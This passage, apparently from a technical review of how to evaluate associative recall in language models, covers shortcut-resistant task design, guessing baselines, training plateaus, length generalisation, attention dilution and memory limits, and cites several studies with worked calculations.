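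Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, used distractors that make it harder to find the right key by comparing only part of it. They wanted data for fine-tuning language models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo already scored about 99% on simple lists of numerical keys and values, so they made a harder version. In it, each key is a group of numbers, and other keys may share some of the target's numbers but not all of them. The query lists the numbers in a random order, so the model can't rely on finding the same string earlier in the prompt.

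This prevents the shortcut only if every part of the target key also occurs in some distractor. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, the target key is (141, 623, 616). Both 141 and 623 occur in other keys, but in the part of the list they print, 616 occurs only in the target. On such a prompt, a model could find the right key by looking only for 616.

A stricter design adds a distractor for each number that a model might ignore. For this target, the distractors could be (141, 623, 208), (141, 616, 350) and (623, 616, 907). Each number in the query then occurs in three keys, so a model that compares only one number is right 33% of the time. Each pair of numbers occurs in two keys, so comparing two gives 50% accuracy. Only comparing all three always identifies the target. Adding more distractors of the same form lowers the scores for partial matching. With nine distractors for each pair,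 comparing two numbers gives 10%.

### Scoring over a few candidates

The guessing level also depends on which answers the researcher allows. Some tests compare the probabilities that a model gives to a few candidate answers and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested two 600-million-parameter language models this way. Each of 200 prompts listed two, three or four pairs, and the model had to rank four candidate values. The wrong candidates came from the same prompt where possible, and otherwise from a larger pool of words and digits.

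The models chose the correct value from four candidates in 56% and 54% of prompts. A model that guesses only among the values in the prompt would score 36%, compared with 25% for guessing among all four candidates. When a prompt has two pairs, only two of the candidates appear in it, so this strategy is right half the time. The 36% is its average across equal numbers of prompts with two, three and four pairs, or (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3.

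The choice of baseline affects how much matching the score suggests. If the better model matches on some prompts and guesses on the rest, a baseline of 25% implies that it matches on 41% of prompts, while a baseline of 36% implies 31%.

The higher baseline of 36% also helps to interpret the results Javadov got by disabling parts of the models. In one model, cutting off the later computation's direct access to the token embeddings lowered accuracy from 54% to 23.5%. That is close to 25% and well below 36%, so the model had apparently lost both its ability to match and its tendency to favour the values in the prompt.

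Scores over candidates and over the full vocabulary can disagree in either direction. Suppose a model gives the correct value a probability of 2%, each of the other listed values 1%, and most of the rest to a line break. Its answer counts as correct when only the listed values are compared, but wrong when it has to produce the answer. When every value is a single token, candidate accuracy can't be lower than full-vocabulary accuracy, because a correct value that is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is also the most probable of the listed values.

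Longer values can reverse this. If the correct value has two tokens, each with probability 0.5, its total probability is 0.25, so a single-token rival with probability 0.3 ranks higher. But a model that writes its most likely token at each step would start with the correct value's first token and could finish it correctly.

When a model chooses its answer from the full vocabulary, it can score below 1/n, the level it would reach by guessing among the n listed values. *DART* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a memory architecture that scored above 96% on MQAR sequences of 256 tokens. When Qian and colleagues removed its added retrieval component after training, two of the three model sizes fell to 0.55% and 0.23%. Versions trained with a different way of reading the memory scored 0.00%. A sequence of 256 tokens has room for fewer than 128 pairs, so guessing among the listed values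 would score at least 0.78%.

### Gaussian Match-and-Copy

In February 2026, Gonon and colleagues published Gaussian Match-and-Copy (GMC), a retrieval task that blocks several of these shortcuts at once. It uses vectors of random numbers, so there are no symbols to memorise. A prompt consists of T context vectors followed by a query vector, and the researchers construct it as follows:

1. Draw the context vectors **e**₁ to **e**_T independently from the same normal distribution, with mean zero.
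2. Choose a hidden position t₀ at random between 1 and T − 1.
3. Make the query by transforming the vector at that position and adding noise: **e** = C**e**ₜ₀ + **ξ**.
4. Make the target from the next vector, again with some noise: **v** = W**e**ₜ₀₊₁ + **ε**.

The matrices C and W stay fixed during training. The vector at t₀ is the key and the next one is the value, but every context vector except the first and last could be either. In the experiments, each number in the query has a correlation of 0.59 to 0.83 with the corresponding number in its match. The researchers scale the noise so that the query has the same distribution as the context vectors.

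The context alone doesn't reveal the matching position t₀, because t₀ is random and all the vectors have the same mean and variance. The query alone doesn't help either, because it has the same distribution whichever position it matches and is independent of the value. Only the correlation between the query and one context vector identifies the match. A model also can't memorise which value goes with which key, because each key and the value after it are drawn independently.

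These properties make it possible to calculate how well a model could do without matching. The researchers measure the mean squared error per coordinate, to which noise in the target contributes 0.01. The target varies by about 1, so always answering zero gives an error of about 1.01. Without comparing the query with the context, the best answer is the average of all T − 1 possible values, which gives an error of 1 − 1/(T − 1) + 0.01, or 0.87 when T is 8. Picking one value at random gives about 1.72, because a wrong value has a larger squared error on average than the average of all the values does.

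Small transformers with two or more layers learned the task, with the usual sudden drop in loss. To see whether an induction circuit had formed, Gonon and colleagues measured how strongly each position attended to the one before it, and how strongly the query attended to the vector after its match. With eight context vectors and nearly uniform attention, the previous-token score starts at about H₈/8, or 0.34, because later positions spread their attention over more vectors, and the query's score starts at about 1/8. In the main run, both scores were still near these levels at training step 120, and by step 200 they had risen close to 1 as the loss fell.

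The timing alone would be weak evidence that the circuit solves the task. But the same timing appeared in models with 2 to 32 layers and across many settings, and no model solved the task without high scores for both heads. Models with one layer never solved it, which fits the theorem about one-layer transformers described earlier. Ablating the heads would test their role more directly.

#### Transfer to handwritten characters

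To test whether the circuit works only on Gaussian vectors, the researchers trained a model on GMC and froze its attention and feed-forward layers. They attached new input and output layers and trained only those on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The prompts had the same two-pair form as in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, and the test characters were new. The frozen model reached 99% accuracy, where guessing between the two labels would give 50%. It needed at most a third of the computation to reach 90% that a model trained from scratch did, and the model trained from scratch did not reach 99% in the time allowed.

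The new input layer processes each token separately, so it can't compare the query with the other images. The frozen layers must do that, which is good evidence that what they learned on GMC carries over to other data. But the new input layer can encode the images in whatever form works best with the frozen layers. Repeating the test with random weights in the frozen layers would be useful, because only that comparison would show how much of the result comes from training on GMC.

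#### How other architectures performed

Gonon and colleagues also compared small transformers with other architectures of similar size and compute. They chose one of the easiest settings, with eight context vectors of 16 numbers each, and gave the other architectures up to ten times as many training steps.

| Model | Final error |
|---|---|
| Transformers (GPT-2 and Llama 3 designs) | About 0.01 |
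| S4, a state space model | About 0.05 |
| H3 and Hyena | Above 0.1 |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Best possible without comparing query and context | 0.87 |

The designers of H3 and Hyena built them to do well on associative recall. Gonon and colleagues conclude that the other architectures fail to solve the task. That is true if solving it means reaching the noise floor, but all of them score far better than 0.87, so they must be using the relation between the query and the context. S4 closes about 95% of the gap between 0.87 and 0.01. These models seem to match imprecisely rather than rely on a shortcut. Training may also partly explain how far they fall short, since all the models used the same learning rate, which the researchers had chosen in experiments with transformers.

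#### Does the task have no shortcut solutions?

The paper presents GMC as a test of retrieval without shortcut solutions, but its abstract acknowledges that squared error permits solutions that don't retrieve anything. For example, a blend of several wrong values could equal the right one by chance. The paper shows that this has zero probability when the vectors have at least T − 1 coordinates, as they do in the standard settings. Even where such blends exist, a model can't select the right one for a new prompt without already having the answer, so this solution could fit the training data but would fail on new prompts.

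They also analysed a simplified model with the previous-token step built in. If gradient descent brings its training error to zero, and several technical conditions hold, the model ends up attending only to the correct match. In some runs, the model moved only partway towards the predicted solution, and they couldn't tell whether it was converging slowly or moving towards a different solution.

The claim is sound for the shortcuts in the table at the start of this section. With eight context vectors, no rule based on position, frequency or markers can get an error below 0.87, and neither can memory. GMC does not rule out partial matching, because it has no distractors that resemble the query in some coordinates and differ in others. The researchers tried vectors of up to 1,024 numbers, and at that size, comparing an eighth of the numbers would find the match almost every time. Because the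 matrix C is fixed, a model also needs to learn only one kind of agreement between query and key. A low error on GMC therefore shows that a model matches, but not that it compares whole keys or could match by another rule.

### Why scores stay flat before matching appears

Transformers trained on retrieval often make little progress for a long time and then suddenly learn to match, so a low score may only mean that training stopped too early. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the delay to the need for sparse attention, where a model concentrates on only a few tokens.

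They analysed a simple model that sees T vectors of d numbers each and has to compute its answer from one of them. It must learn both how to turn that vector into the answer and where to direct its attention. Let w measure its progress on the first task, and let a be the extra attention score for the relevant vector. Both start at zero, and early in training they change at the rates

dw/dt = (1 + a)/(T√d) and da/dt = w/(T√d).

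At first, only w grows, because attending to the relevant vector doesn't reduce the loss until the model can use that vector. w grows slowly, since the relevant vector gets only 1/T of the attention. With τ = T√d, the solution is w = sinh(t/τ) and a = cosh(t/τ) − 1. At t = τ/10, w has reached 0.1 but a is only 0.005. Later, each speeds up the other and both grow exponentially, which produces the sudden drop in loss. Since τ is proportional to T, the drop comes later for longer inputs.

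The researchers then trained four-layer transformers on key-value retrieval and counted the training steps until accuracy reached 5%. The step count was proportional to the vocabulary size to the power 0.79 and the number of pairs to the power 2.25. Doubling the vocabulary multiplied the step count by about 1.7, and doubling the number of pairs multiplied it by about 4.8. The researchers suggest that the number of pairs matters so much because the model has to learn two sparse attention patterns together, one for each step of the induction circuit.

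The 5% threshold is too low for short lists. With fewer than 20 pairs, guessing among the listed values scores more than 5%, so the recorded time may be when the model learned to guess among them. A threshold well above 1/n, where n is the number of pairs, would date the start of matching more reliably.

The fitted formula can also help check whether an experiment stopped too early. For eight pairs and 128 tokens, it gives a plateau of about 2,700 steps, well above the 1,000 steps for which Pandey and Singh trained their softmax baseline. Their model and training set-up were different, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it supports the suspicion that the baseline needed more training.

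Repeating the queried pair within a prompt shortens the plateau. In the simple model, B copies of the relevant vector receive B times as much attention at the start, which divides the waiting time by B. In the retrieval experiments, repetition within prompts made learning up to four times faster. Querying two particular tokens more often than the others across the training data made learning up to twice as fast.

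However, repeating the queried pair within a prompt brings back the shortcut of choosing the most common value. All the other keys occur once and have different values, so the most common value is the right answer whenever the queried pair occurs at least twice. With 32 pairs and four copies on average, the researchers' sampling procedure would repeat the queried pair in 92% of prompts. A model using this shortcut could answer at least 92% of prompts correctly without comparing any keys, but its accuracy would fall to 3.1% on prompts without repetition.

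Zucchet and colleagues tested their models on prompts without repetition and found that moderate repetition in training still helped, while too much led to strategies that didn't generalise. In some runs with heavy repetition, test accuracy began to rise late in training. They attribute this to the few training prompts in which the queried pair occurred only once, where choosing the most common value doesn't work.

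## Testing on numbers of pairs the model has not seen

A perfect score after training shows that a model can handle lists as long as those it trained on. Researchers then change the number of pairs to find out whether the model has learned a rule that works for lists of any length.

The matching rule doesn't depend on the number of pairs. In the induction circuit, the earlier head uses the same weights at every position to mark each value with the key before it, and the later head compares the query with all the marks at once. Adding a fifth pair, B 6, to the worked prompt gives the later head one more mark to compare but requires no change to the weights.

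Other solutions do depend on the count. A network could learn a separate comparison for each slot in the list: if the query equals token 1, return token 2; if it equals token 3, return token 4; and so on. After training on four pairs, it would have no comparison for a fifth. This network matches by the definition used here, because it compares the query with the keys, but it does so only in the slots it trained on. The wide one-layer transformer described earlier has a similar limit, because it must learn to unpack each slot's value from its vectors. Changing the pair count therefore mainly tests how general the matching is.

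### Held-out and larger pair counts

Suppose a researcher trains a model on prompts with 2, 4, 8 and 16 pairs, then tests it with 6, 12, 32 and 64. The keys and values come from the same large sets throughout, so no test symbol is new. Without padding, the query in a prompt with n pairs is at position 2n + 1.

| Pairs | Use | Position of the query |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Training | 5 |
| 4 | Training | 9 |
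| 6 | Held-out test | 13 |
| 8 | Training | 17 |
| 12 | Held-out test | 25 |
| 16 | Training | 33 |
| 32 | Out-of-distribution test | 65 |
| 64 | Out-of-distribution test | 129 |

The held-out counts, 6 and 12, lie inside the training range and reveal a different fault from the larger counts. A model might learn a separate lookup for each position where a query occurred in training. It would work with the query at position 5, 9, 17 or 33, but it would fail with 6 and 12 pairs, which put the query at positions 13 and 25, where only keys stood in training. A model with one comparison per slot, usable from any later position, would pass with 6 and 12 pairs because all of those slots occur in training. With 32 pairs it could still find the first 16 keys and answer half of the queries, and with 64 pairs it could answer a quarter.

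| 6 and 12 pairs | 32 and 64 pairs | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | One matching rule for all slots, at least up to 64 pairs |
| Pass | Fail | Matching tied to the trained slots, or a general rule that longer prompts disrupt |
| Fail | Fail | Lookups tied to the trained counts |
| Fail | Pass | Probably a fault in the test, such as a difference in formatting |

The second row is the common case and is difficult to interpret, but accuracy by slot helps. A model tied to the trained slots gets queries for the first 16 pairs right and guesses on the rest (or gets the last 16 right, if it finds slots by counting back from the query). If the model has learned a general rule that is failing, we would expect errors throughout the list, though perhaps more far from the query.

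### Correcting for guessing

Accuracy falls as lists get longer even when the mechanism stays the same, because lucky guesses become rarer. Suppose a model matches with probability p and otherwise guesses among the n listed values. Its accuracy is

a = p + (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.5, this gives the following scores.

| Pairs | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at p = 0.5 | 75% | 62.5% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 51.6% | 50.8% |

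A plot of these scores would look like a model that struggles with longer lists, but it matches on exactly half of the prompts throughout. Solving for p removes the effect:

p = (na − 1)/(n − 1).

The correction can also reveal an improvement. If a model scores 75% with both 2 and 32 pairs, its p rises from 0.5 to 0.74.

Short lists give noisier estimates of p. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of p in the table's example is 2.7 percentage points at 2 pairs and 1.6 at 32. It is larger at 2 pairs because the formula then doubles any error in the measured accuracy.

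The formula holds only if all the values in a prompt differ. If values can repeat, a listed value picked at random may be correct even when it comes from the wrong pair, and the guessing rate is g = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)/V, where V is the number of possible values. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* draws its values from only 26 symbols, so with 32 pairs a random pick is correct 6.9% of the time, more than twice 1/32. The corrected score is p = (a − g)/(1 − g).

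A negative p means the model does worse than guessing among the listed values, perhaps because it often gives answers that aren't in the list. A p of about 0.5 can also come from a model that narrows every answer to two candidates, so the loss is worth checking too.

### How attention spreads over a longer list

A model with a sound matching rule can still fail on long lists because attention is a competition. A head gives every position a score, then softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the correct position scores m points higher than each of the n − 1 distractors, which all have the same score. The correct position then receives the weight

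e^m / (e^m + n − 1).

In attention dilution, each added distractor receives a little of the total attention weight, so the weight on the correct position falls even though the margin m stays the same.

| Pairs | Weight on the correct position at m = 4 | Margin needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.89 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 4.9 |
| 32 | 0.64 | 5.6 |
| 64 | 0.46 | 6.3 |
| 512 | 0.10 | 8.4 |

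The margin needed for a fixed weight grows with the logarithm of the list's length, by about 0.7 for each doubling. In *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) construct an attention layer that provably solves associative recall. The layer multiplies its attention scores by a factor that must also grow with the logarithm of the length of the longest prompt it handles.

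Dilution lowers the weight on the correct position gradually. If a head trained on up to 16 pairs gives that position a weight of 0.99 at 16 pairs, its margin is 7.3. At the same margin, the weight is still 0.96 with 64 pairs and 0.74 with 512. If a model with such a sharp head collapses at 64 pairs, the cause is probably something other than dilution.

A model can still answer correctly when the correct position gets a low weight. At m = 4 and 512 pairs, that position gets a weight of 0.10 and each distractor gets 0.0018. If the values all differ and the output depends only on these weights, the correct value is still 55 times as likely as any other. The model would give it a probability of about 0.10, so the loss would rise to 2.3 nats while accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy falls once the rest of the network's contributions to the output outweigh the weakened signal. This is another reason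 to report loss together with accuracy.

In practice, distractors don't all have the same score, and longer lists make it more likely that one of them beats the correct key. Suppose the distractors' scores vary independently around their average, and the correct key's score is three standard deviations above it. At least one distractor then scores higher than the correct key in 0.9% of prompts with 8 pairs and in 50% of prompts with 512 pairs. A larger difference between the scores of matching and non-matching keys, relative to the variation in the scores, would make these errors less common. Making the head sharper doesn't fix them, because it would concentrate on the wrong pair.

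The induction circuit can lose accuracy in both of its steps, because each head has to pick one position among many. If the earlier head's attention spreads out, the information it writes mixes content from several positions.

### Positions the model has never used

In the design above, training prompts end at position 33 and the 64-pair prompts end at position 129. How much this matters depends on the positional encoding, which is how a transformer represents word order. Some models learn a separate vector for each position. In these models, the vectors for positions 34 to 129 would be untrained, which causes the same problem as the untrained embeddings of unseen symbols.

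Other encodings use the distance between two tokens. RoPE, which most current language models use, rotates each vector that attention compares by an angle that depends on its position, so the result depends on how far apart the tokens are. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the attention score in proportion to the distance. With a penalty of 1/256 per token, a pair 1,024 tokens back loses 4 points relative to one next to the query, enough to cancel a margin of 4. A model can also have no position encoding (NoPE), in which case its only information about order comes from each token being able to attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

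Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, used algorithmic tasks to test the effect of unseen positions. Li and colleagues measured how recall changes with prompt length. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, varied only the distance.

| Study | Task | Training range | Test range | Positional encoding |
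|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | 15 algorithmic tasks | 1 to 40 tokens | 41 to 500 tokens | Six options, including none, and randomised versions |
| Li and colleagues | Associative recall | 128 tokens | Longer prompts | Short convolutions, compared with other architectures |
| Nevermann and Gros | Delayed copying | Delays of 15 to 25 tokens | Delays outside that range | NoPE, ALiBi and RoPE |

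Ruoss and colleagues trained models on short sequences but numbered the tokens as if they came from long ones. For each batch, they drew a random set of numbers between 1 and 2,048, sorted them and used them as the tokens' positions, so a 40-token sequence might include positions 12, 75 and 1,903. The models learned from the order of the numbers, and their training included large numbers. This raised accuracy on unseen lengths by 12 percentage points on average. On Missing Duplicate, a string task where guessing gives 50%, the accuracy of a model with relative positions rose from 54% to 100%.

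Since the training sequences were no longer than before, the improvement must come from the positions. But positions can't fully explain the failures on longer sequences, because some tasks hardly improved. Binary multiplication stayed within three points of the 50% guessing level under every encoding. Ruoss and colleagues identify a separate cause of failure, which is that attention becomes less peaked on longer sequences. None of their tasks was key-value retrieval, so the improvement there may be larger or smaller.

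Li and colleagues avoided the problem by building the marking step into the architecture. They added a short convolution to attention, which can move information from each token to its neighbour, so a single layer can compare the query with the key before each value. After training on prompts of 128 tokens, this model remained perfectly accurate on longer prompts, while two-layer versions of other architectures got worse. Li and colleagues attribute Mamba's decline to its fixed memory and the attention-only models' decline to their positional encodings.

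They also proved that any model in a simplified version of this family that solves associative recall accurately enough at one length also solves it at others. Unusually, the theorem covers what training finds as well as what the architecture could represent. But its guarantee weakens with length because the permitted error in the attention weights grows in proportion to the number of tokens in the test prompt, so an error that is tiny at 128 tokens can matter at 100,000.

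In the experiment by Nevermann and Gros, every input has 256 tokens, so test prompts contain no new positions. The model must copy ten random tokens after a delay, and only the delay changes. All three encodings worked well on the trained delays. Outside that range, NoPE did best and RoPE did worst. Training on a wider range of delays improved performance on unseen delays, but the improvement was smaller than the increase in the range.

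The copying task has no keys. One control token marks the end of the source and another marks where the copy begins, so the model may have to count back to find the first token. After that, it could in principle find each remaining token by locating the one it just copied in the source and taking the token that follows. The drop outside the trained delays suggests that the models relied at least partly on distance. A model that retrieves values by matching keys has less need to measure distance, so we shouldn't assume it would fail in the same way.

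The best encoding also differs between tasks. Li and colleagues found that leaving out the encoding worked best for delayed copying but was not viable for associative recall with ordinary attention. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, also found that models need different encodings for different tasks to generalise to longer inputs. A failure at 64 pairs under one encoding is therefore weak evidence about transformers in general.

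### Limits on what a fixed memory can hold

State space models and other recurrent networks have a further limit, because all the pairs have to fit into their fixed-size memory. If each value is an independent draw from V possibilities, it carries log₂ V bits of information, and storing n of them takes at least

n log₂ V bits.

With 4,096 possible values, each value takes 12 bits, so the values in 16 pairs take 192 bits and those in 64 pairs take 768. A transformer doesn't face a fixed memory limit in the same form, because its memory grows with the prompt.

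Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, uses this argument to prove that a model with a fixed-size memory can't recall a number of pairs that grows in proportion to the length of its input. Allowing some errors only slightly reduces the memory needed. Zhou uses Fano's inequality, which relates the error rate to the information a memory must hold. With 4,096 possible values and a 10% error rate, the memory must hold about 10.3 bits per pair, compared with 12 for perfect recall.

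Small models usually fail long before they reach the limit set by the size of their memory. A memory of 1,024 numbers with 16 bits each has 16,384 bits, enough in principle for 1,365 values of 12 bits. Zhou found experimentally that models recall fewer pairs than the theory permits. A model has to learn to write pairs into the memory and read them out without mixing them up.

In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a recurrent model called Gated DeltaNet scored 52% with 32 pairs, although its memory was large enough to hold their values. Storing 32 values from a set of 26 takes 150 bits, and the memory held 1,024 numbers, so even one bit per number would have been enough. Adding a short convolution, which combines each token with the three before it but does not enlarge the recurrent memory, raised the score to 98%. Raising the learning rate instead brought it to 87%.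 The low score therefore came from how the model learned to use its memory.

To argue that a model has run out of memory, a researcher should vary the size of the memory as well as the number of pairs. If doubling the memory roughly doubles the number of pairs the model can recall, limited capacity is a plausible cause. If it makes no difference, the cause may be the training, or strong gating that weakens the memory of early pairs, as in the study by Tong and colleagues.

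### Varying the pair count and the prompt length separately

Going from 16 to 64 pairs also lengthens the prompt from 33 to 129 tokens, so the number of pairs and prompt length change together. Tests that give released language models longer and longer lists have the same problem. A crossed design uses filler to separate the two variables. Each cell in this table gives the number of filler tokens.

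| Pairs | 33 tokens in all | 129 tokens in all | 513 tokens in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 120 | 504 |
| 16 | 0 | 96 | 480 |
| 64 | Not possible | 0 | 384 |

Within a row, only the prompt length changes. Within a column, the length stays fixed while the number of pairs and the amount of filler change. Suppose a model scores 100% with 16 pairs in 33 tokens and 30% with 64 pairs in 129 tokens. If it still scores 100% with 16 pairs padded to 129 tokens, the longer prompt alone doesn't cause the failure, and the extra pairs are the more likely cause. If it scores 30% there too, length alone is enough to explain the decline.

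The researcher should scatter the pairs through the filler, because otherwise the distance between pair and query will change with the amount of padding. They can also train on 2 to 16 pairs with enough filler to reach 513 tokens, so that the test has no unseen positions and only the number of pairs falls outside the training range.

*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* shows why the number of pairs should be tested separately from length. Recurrent models that could recall 32 pairs got gradually worse as the number of pairs rose. But when the prompt listed only 4 pairs, followed by a long stretch of distractor tokens and then the query, their accuracy fell to about 2%, the level of guessing. Several kinds of recurrent memory failed in this way, even at the shortest length tested, 64 tokens. A two-layer attention model solved the task perfectly.

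Four pairs take far less memory than 32, so capacity can't explain the failure. The models had to learn to keep the pairs while ignoring everything after them, but they rarely did so in training. A curriculum that gradually increased the distance between the pairs and the query raised the same architecture's accuracy from 2.1% to 100%. Of ten training runs, seven succeeded with the curriculum and one without it. At 512 tokens, a curriculum on a fixed schedule failed in all six runs, while one that increased the distance only while accuracy held up succeeded in all six. These results are preliminary, come from very small models, and have not been peer reviewed, but one successful run is enough to show that the architecture can do the task.

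#### Keeping the keys fixed as the prompt grows

In *Screening Is Enough*, Nakanishi (2026) introduced ABCDigits, a benchmark that lengthens the prompt without adding keys. Every prompt assigns a six-digit number to each of the 26 capital letters, in lines such as A=967892, and ends with a query such as L=. Prompts range from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens. Nakanishi fills them by repeating the lines for the other 25 letters. The line for the queried letter occurs only once, at one of five depths, and there are 1,000 prompts for each combination of depth and length.

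Nakanishi makes the letter frequencies very uneven so that the queried letter isn't the only one that occurs once, as it would be if the others were repeated equally often. Each of the 25 other letters first gets one line. The remaining lines are random repeats, with each letter twice as likely as the next. If a line takes about ten tokens, about 16 of the other letters also occur only once in the shortest prompts (4,096 tokens), and about 11 do in the longest (131,072 tokens). A model that picked at random among the letters that occur once would score about 6% on the shortest prompts and 8% on the longest, little more than the 4% for guessing among all 26.

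As prompts get longer, ABCDigits keeps the memory load constant but increases the competition for attention. The 26 numbers always take about 520 bits, so a fixed-size memory doesn't need more room for longer prompts. But attention gives weight to positions rather than distinct keys, so a thousand repeats of A=967892 compete with the queried line a thousand times. In the dilution formula, n is therefore the number of competing lines, not 26, and it grows about 32-fold from the shortest prompts to the longest.

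The models were general language models that had trained on text sequences of 4,096 tokens. Nakanishi compared 12 attention mechanisms in otherwise matched models of 353 million parameters. For models with RoPE, the tests used YaRN, a method that rescales positions so that longer prompts fit the trained range. Only one mechanism both predicted long texts well and retrieved reliably beyond the training length. This was Nakanishi's own, called screening, which gives each key a relevance that doesn't depend on the other keys. With a similarity s between −1 and 1 and a learned width r, the relevance before an adjustment for distance is

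max(1 − (1 − s)/r, 0)².

With r = 0.5, a perfect match has a relevance of 1, a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.64, and a similarity of 0.5 or less gives exactly zero. Lines below the threshold therefore add nothing, however many the prompt repeats.

The result fits the dilution account, since softmax lacks this property and screening has it. But it doesn't isolate dilution, because the full screening mechanism also changes the positional encoding and limits how far some heads can attend. In the ablations, a version with RoPE and no such limits retrieved much worse than one with RoPE and learned limits, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the whole improvement. Each mechanism also had only one training run.

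Models with ALiBi, or with attention limited to a sliding window of recent tokens, still predicted long texts well but couldn't retrieve distant lines. ALiBi's distance penalty is a simple explanation for its retrieval failures. The next word in ordinary text depends mostly on nearby words, so a model can lose its ability to find distant pairs with little effect on its average loss on text.

#### Competing records

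A few distractors that score close to the correct key can take more weight from it than hundreds that score far below it. The dilution formula doesn't capture this because it treats all distractors alike. Suppose four distractors score 1 point below the correct key and another 500 score 10 points below it. The correct position gets a weight of 0.40. Without the four close distractors, it would get 0.98, even with the other 500.

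In September 2026, Cheng, Xu and colleagues tested this in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* with small models that already had a working induction circuit. They retrained only the embeddings of the key words, so that words in the same category had similar embeddings. A query such as "pleasant" could then retrieve the label that followed "wonderful". Accuracy on such matches rose from 36% to 100%.

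The researchers then asked for exact matches again and added other records to the prompt. Records from the same category reduced recall if they had different answers, but not if they had the correct answer. Records from other categories did not reduce recall. Accuracy remained stable when unrelated padding made the prompt longer but the number of conflicting records stayed the same.

Cheng and colleagues located the problem by swapping parts of the model's internal vectors. Replacing the attention keys of the conflicting records with keys from unrelated records restored recall, and putting conflicting keys into a prompt without conflicts caused the failure. Swapping the attention values had neither effect. The competition therefore arises when the model compares the query with the keys, before it copies any value.

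The models had been retrained to be worse at distinguishing words within a category, so ordinary models may be less sensitive to such conflicts. The experiment still matters for tests of pair count. If a researcher adds pairs whose keys resemble the queried one, such as numbers that share most of their digits, accuracy may fall because the keys are similar and not because there are more of them. Drawing all keys at random doesn't fully prevent this, since a longer list is more likely to include a close match. Measuring the similarity between the query and its nearest distractor at each count would show how much the difficulty has changed.

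### A fall from 100% to zero

*Kathleen Remembers* (Fountzoulas, 2026), a small study from August, reports a much sharper failure. An attention head retrieved distant items perfectly in 512-byte inputs but scored 0% in 2,048-byte inputs, where chance is about 3.8%. Taken alone, these results suggest that attention can't retrieve anything beyond its training length.

The inputs are random filler words with one or more marked key-value pairs among them. Longer inputs add only filler, so the result concerns prompt length rather than the number of pairs. The model is also very different from a normal transformer. It is a recurrent network with a single attention head, 211,000 parameters, and no position table that would limit the length of its input.

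Dilution is unlikely to be the whole cause. If the head assigned the right position a weight of 0.9 among 512 equally weak competitors, the same margin would give it 0.69 among 2,048. Even a weight of 0.5 would fall to 0.20, still far more than any other position would get.

The score is also lower than guessing would produce. A model that had lost the pair and guessed letters at random would get about 1 in 26 right, or 3.8%. The recurrent network without any attention head scored 3.8% at 512 bytes but 0% at 2,048, so its output had apparently moved away from the possible answers. The study proposes a model that adds a memory, called a notebook, to the same network, and Fountzoulas found this kind of drift in an earlier version of that model. At 2,048 bytes, the notebook's own output was right 90% of the time, but the full model scored 0.5% because the recurrent network's output overwhelmed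 the notebook's.

Training on varied lengths from 128 to 512 bytes fixed this for the notebook, which then scored 81% at 2,048 bytes. The attention head's score of zero comes from the same final round of experiments. The head may have attended to the right position but had too little influence on the output, or it may have attended to the wrong position because the recurrent network supplied it with distorted vectors. Reading the head's output separately, as Fountzoulas did for the notebook, would distinguish between these explanations.

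On ordinary text, the same kind of attention head still helped with repeated words at 2,048 bytes. Fountzoulas therefore limits the claim to exact recall of something that occurred once, and describes the head as a small comparison model without the usual techniques for longer inputs. The paper reports one run for the attention head and two for the notebook, and Fountzoulas has filed a provisional patent application on the notebook. The experiment shows that one small hybrid failed on longer inputs, but it is poor evidence about attention in general.

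### Why success at unseen counts says more than failure

A model tied to its trained slots has almost no way to pass at 64 pairs, so a pass is strong evidence that the model isn't tied to them. A model that has learned general matching can still fail for many reasons, including diluted attention, untrained positions, similar keys and a memory that is too small or poorly used.

A pass can be much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a general matcher passes at 64 pairs only 40% of the time, because these problems are common, and that a slot-bound model passes 2% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of general matching by 20 (40% / 2%), while a failure divides them by only about 1.6 (98% / 60%).

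Larger counts also make it harder to succeed by comparing only part of a key. When the keys are random strings from an alphabet of 64, as in the earlier example, a model that compares only the first token scores 89% with 16 pairs but 64% with 64 pairs. Passing at the larger count is therefore also evidence against this shortcut, but not against shortcuts that work equally well at any count, such as returning the last value when half of the queries ask for the last pair.

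Altabaa and colleagues found the same imbalance when they compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the performance of trained models. One theory, C-RASP, describes attention as plain averaging, so it predicts that transformers will find repeated induction hard, where the answer to one lookup becomes the query for the next. But small transformers learned the task and generalised to longer inputs, which shows that the theory leaves out something important.

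Failures were harder to interpret. Several theories correctly predict that transformers will struggle with parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones). According to these theories, transformers can't represent the solution for long inputs. But the trained models could not even fit their training data, which points to a problem with optimisation, so the theories may be wrong about the cause.

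A failure is more informative when the researcher has removed other possible causes. Suppose a model trained with filler has used every position in the test, has enough memory, and faces no unusually similar keys. If it still answers correctly only for the first 16 slots, the best explanation is that its matching is tied to those slots.

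## Conflict prompts: when matching and a shortcut disagree

Unseen symbols and longer lists make many shortcuts less successful. A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it more directly with a conflict prompt, on which matching and the shortcut give different answers. To build one, the researcher defines the shortcut precisely enough to predict its answer, then changes the prompt until that answer is wrong.

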